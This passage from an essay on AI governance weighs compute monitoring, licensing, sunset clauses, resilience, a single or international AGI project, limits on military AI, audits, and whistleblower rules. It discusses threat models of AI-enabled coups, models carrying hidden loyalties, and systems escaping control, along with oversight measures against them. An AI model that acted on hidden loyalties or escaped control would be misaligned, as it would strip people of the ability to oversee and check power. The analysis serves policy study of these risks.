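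Some supporters of compute limits share this fear. A 2024 report, quoted in New Humanist, proposed monitoring compute worldwide but warned that this could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". The investor Peter Thiel called the proposal a blueprint for totalitarianism that might lead to the monitoring of every keystroke on every computer. That is an exaggeration, because a register of chip sales or a power meter at a data centre would not reveal anyone's keystrokes.

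Legislators could limit the inspectors' power by requiring a court warrant to search any facility below a set size. Small secret projects would then be harder to find. A high threshold would still cover most of the data centres needed to replace a civil service with AI, but it would do much less to stop someone from secretly training a model that escapes control or helps a terrorist.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

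A government might take such powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, it burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. A licensing law for AI would restrict companies before anyone has shown harm, and because of what others might do with their models. But it would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed it after open debate.

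The precedents are mixed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software include a way for officials to read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive branch itself eventually undid these restrictions. But after the invention of dynamite led to widespread terrorist attacks, Americans accepted an expansion of government surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI would produce a lasting expansion, because each new AI capability, and each later technology, would be a reason for further controls.

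In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks extraordinary rules may be justified because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. They ask people who hold this view to say where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict AI researchers' movements between countries.

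One way to set a limit in advance is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless its supporters win a new vote in the legislature. New Humanist notes that the EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no strict sunset clause. Under a sunset clause, companies could still lobby for a necessary rule to lapse, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could renew whatever he liked. Legislators might therefore make search powers expire quickly while keeping the less intrusive register of chips.

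### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think nonproliferation, whether through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, relies too heavily on a single barrier. If somebody leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on that barrier would have few other defences.

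Nonproliferation would also leave more of the economy dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one could affect everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees would have the access that some safety research requires.

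Software security is their main example of resilience. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became a standard part of defence because software makers used them on their own products. The transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

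Some of these measures, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would be useful whatever happens with AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that others, such as promoting open-weight models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Spreading AI widely protects people from a powerful few but makes a dangerous system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading AI cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

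Resilience is a weaker answer to a permanent seizure of power than to a cyberattack, because a hospital can restore its files, but citizens may have no way to restore the checks on their government once all of them are gone. A free press, competing developers and well-defended computer systems would make a seizure harder, but they would have to be in place beforehand, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government has been slow to invest in them. They also accept that short restrictions on new models could give defenders time to prepare, so a government could combine such restrictions with resilience.

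### Should there be one Western project?

A government could instead merge its country's AI developers into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that this would probably do more harm than good.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies. The benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow that race, and competitors have reasons to expose each other's failures and advertise their own safety.

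The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could speed up the American project and give it a longer lead, which it could later use to proceed more cautiously. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large official project might be slow and less inventive. Suppose the United States starts six months ahead and pooling adds four months to its lead. If China's response then cuts the lead by three months and bureaucratic delays cut it by two, the United States ends up only five months ahead. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government that merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down at the crucial moment.

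The effect on security is just as uncertain. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing their model weights to a thief, the chance that at least one lost them would be about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below 41%. It could afford better protection and would have government help, but it would also be a far more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder. Governments could require strong security at several companies without merging them.

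Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effect on power. Without competitors, a single project has less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. No rival would have both the skill and the motive to discover hidden loyalties in its models. The project would also be closer to the president, who can supervise one project more closely than five. A law could require the project to let other companies adapt its models and sell access, or forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. But competing developers have to sell their products to survive, while a single project would share access only because a policy required it to, and its leaders might get the policy changed.

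*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, argues against a single AI project even if its leaders mean well. Everyone else would depend on their goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master. People normally behave decently partly because they need others, so leaders who no longer needed anyone would have less reason to do so. The project might also attract people who wanted to take it over.

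Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail to control a race between companies, or only a single project might be secure enough. China might lack the chips to respond. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce that risk. They reject the argument that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably leave fewer developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, there is room for at least two developers.

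### MacAskill's international project

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a colleague of Hadshar and Davidson, tentatively favours an AGI project run by several democracies. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he models it on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. He wants the project to have a monopoly, at least briefly, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking it. He wants several countries in charge so that no single country can use superintelligence to rule the world. He expects each country to demand safeguards because it fears the others.

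The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join. Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside it. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

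The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and whom it should obey, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15%, so all nine would have 67%, just above two thirds. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else combined would have only 48%, but it could not pass one alone.

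These votes would restrain an American president only if he obeyed them. Half the chips would be in the United States, and he might order soldiers to seize them. The divided weights and foreign-held shutdown switches are meant to be harder to override, but MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might reject the switches. The project would also have great power over countries outside it. Those that broke its rules would lose all AI-related trade, and the voting system would underrepresent most of the world's people.

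MacAskill disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson less than their conclusions suggest. He compares an international project with a purely American one, a United Nations project and regulated private companies. His main doubts are about whether the international project would be better than private companies, because he shares Hadshar and Davidson's worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. He has also grown more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks a very large intelligence explosion is less likely and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

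### Limits on what AI may do for one leader

Some rules are meant to prevent the concentration of power directly. Forethought's report on coups proposes that no one person should be able to command enough military AI to take over the state. Orders to large groups of robots might have to go through many human officers or be approved by several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto illegal orders. More speculatively, the report suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Each weapon would also have a remote off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgment.

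Requiring five officials to approve would offer little protection if the president could dismiss any who refused. Legislators could let opposition parties or judges choose some of the officials. Armies would also need to check whose AI their suppliers use. If three manufacturers all used the same company's AI to design their robots, that company could still put a hidden loyalty into every robot.

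Developers could train all AI systems to follow the law, but somebody has to decide what the law means when it is disputed. If millions of robots obeyed whatever a court or committee decided, its members could seize power by issuing an absurd ruling. Human soldiers might ignore such a ruling. Forethought suggests training AI to predict what the committee would decide in good faith, but admits that this is hard to define.

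A leader could try to repeal such rules before a coup, but the rules may still help because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Some rules would also be harder to repeal than others. For example, a government can't change its contract with an AI supplier without the supplier's agreement, although the pressure on Anthropic in June suggests that a supplier may find it hard to refuse.

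### Sharing access

Sharing advanced AI widely makes it harder for a leader to gain a decisive advantage, but it can also help terrorists. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends weighing these risks against each other. Forethought's report on coups recommends deciding who gets access based on what a system can do. Systems that can break into computers would go first to those who protect important networks. The public could usually have systems that are good at political strategy, but where that is too risky, auditors and all political parties should have access. Only governments and supervised contractors should develop AI-designed weapons, and several public bodies should oversee the work.

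Hadshar and Davidson suggest that regulators could also make the leading developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. This would limit its lead without handing over its newest system. However, a political party with the same model as the president would still be at a disadvantage if the party could afford to run only ten copies and the president could run a million. Sharing access to models therefore has to include enough computing power to run them.

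### Audits, evaluators and whistleblowers

SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Auditors may see unredacted documents and must judge whether the company has followed the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The company then publishes a redacted report within 30 days. Tam notes in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would also require audits or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

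The Illinois audit could expose careless security, including weak protection against employees who tamper with unreleased models. But the law was not designed to prevent a coup. It defines catastrophic risk as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An obedient AI that helped its owner take over the government might do none of these. Developers must report tampering with a model's weights only if it results in death or injury.

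An audit for hidden loyalties would have to go further. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Developers could also save a digital fingerprint of each model's weights in several places, so that anyone could tell if the weights later changed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company throughout the year and so might notice something that an annual audit would miss. The evaluators might also become friendly with the people they are watching, so it would help if they reported to several outside bodies.

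Employees may know more than either. Illinois requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Staff can also call a hotline at the state attorney general's office, which matters if they suspect their own chief executive. The act defines "covered employees" as those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an accountant who noticed someone diverting compute. California's law lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while New York's has no whistleblower provisions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

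AI may replace many of these employees, but AI systems could also raise the alarm. Forethought suggests that they alert several independent bodies when someone asks them for help with a coup. Developers would have to prevent false alarms and stop the person giving the orders from turning the alerts off.

### Which rules bind governments?

SB 315 binds companies but not governments. It applies to "persons", which it defines as individuals and nongovernmental organisations, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The California and New York laws contain the same exclusion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. American states have little authority over the federal government, so Congress would have to write most of the rules that bind it.

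Some rules would bind governments directly, such as limits on who may command military robots, a minimum number of suppliers for an army, and a ban on using official AI for a party's benefit. Legislative committees could inspect records of how officials use AI, and courts could hear challenges from people harmed by that use. Forethought wants members of all major parties to receive these records, because a president's own party might ignore his abuses.

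Other measures could bind both companies and governments. A contract between an AI company and an army could let either veto a dangerous use. Audits and whistleblower protection could apply to government projects as well as private ones, but only if the law covered officials and gave inspectors security clearances. Secrecy makes this difficult, because an army has good reasons to hide what its systems can do, and a general planning a coup would cite the same reasons.

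### Four policies compared

The table compares how four policies would shift power, assuming that governments enforce them.

| Policy | Who loses power | Who gains it | What checks the gainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Developers that hoped to build it | The enforcement agency, sellers of permitted AI, and any country outside the ban | Courts, legislators and sunset clauses at home, and treaty inspections abroad |
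| Licensing | Newcomers and publishers of open-weight models | The licensing agency and firms that already have licences | Published criteria, appeals and competition law |
| Transparency rules | Developers, which lose some secrecy | Regulators, auditors, journalists and the public | Conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules |
| Single project | Competing developers and countries left out | The project's leaders and the governments behind it | Legislators, courts and any partner governments, but no competitors |

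Transparency rules concentrate power the least, but they don't stop a developer that openly builds something dangerous. A licensing agency can stop such a developer, and it would not have a superintelligence of its own. The leaders of a single project could both prevent others from building a superintelligence and use their own, which makes a single project the riskiest of the four options if its safeguards fail.

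Governments could also combine these policies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several projects might continue but need a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable model. Alternatively, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then provide private companies with models slightly behind its best.

Exemptions could change who gains from a ban. If the law stopped companies but let the armed forces continue, the result could be a single secret project with no competitors or customers to restrain it.
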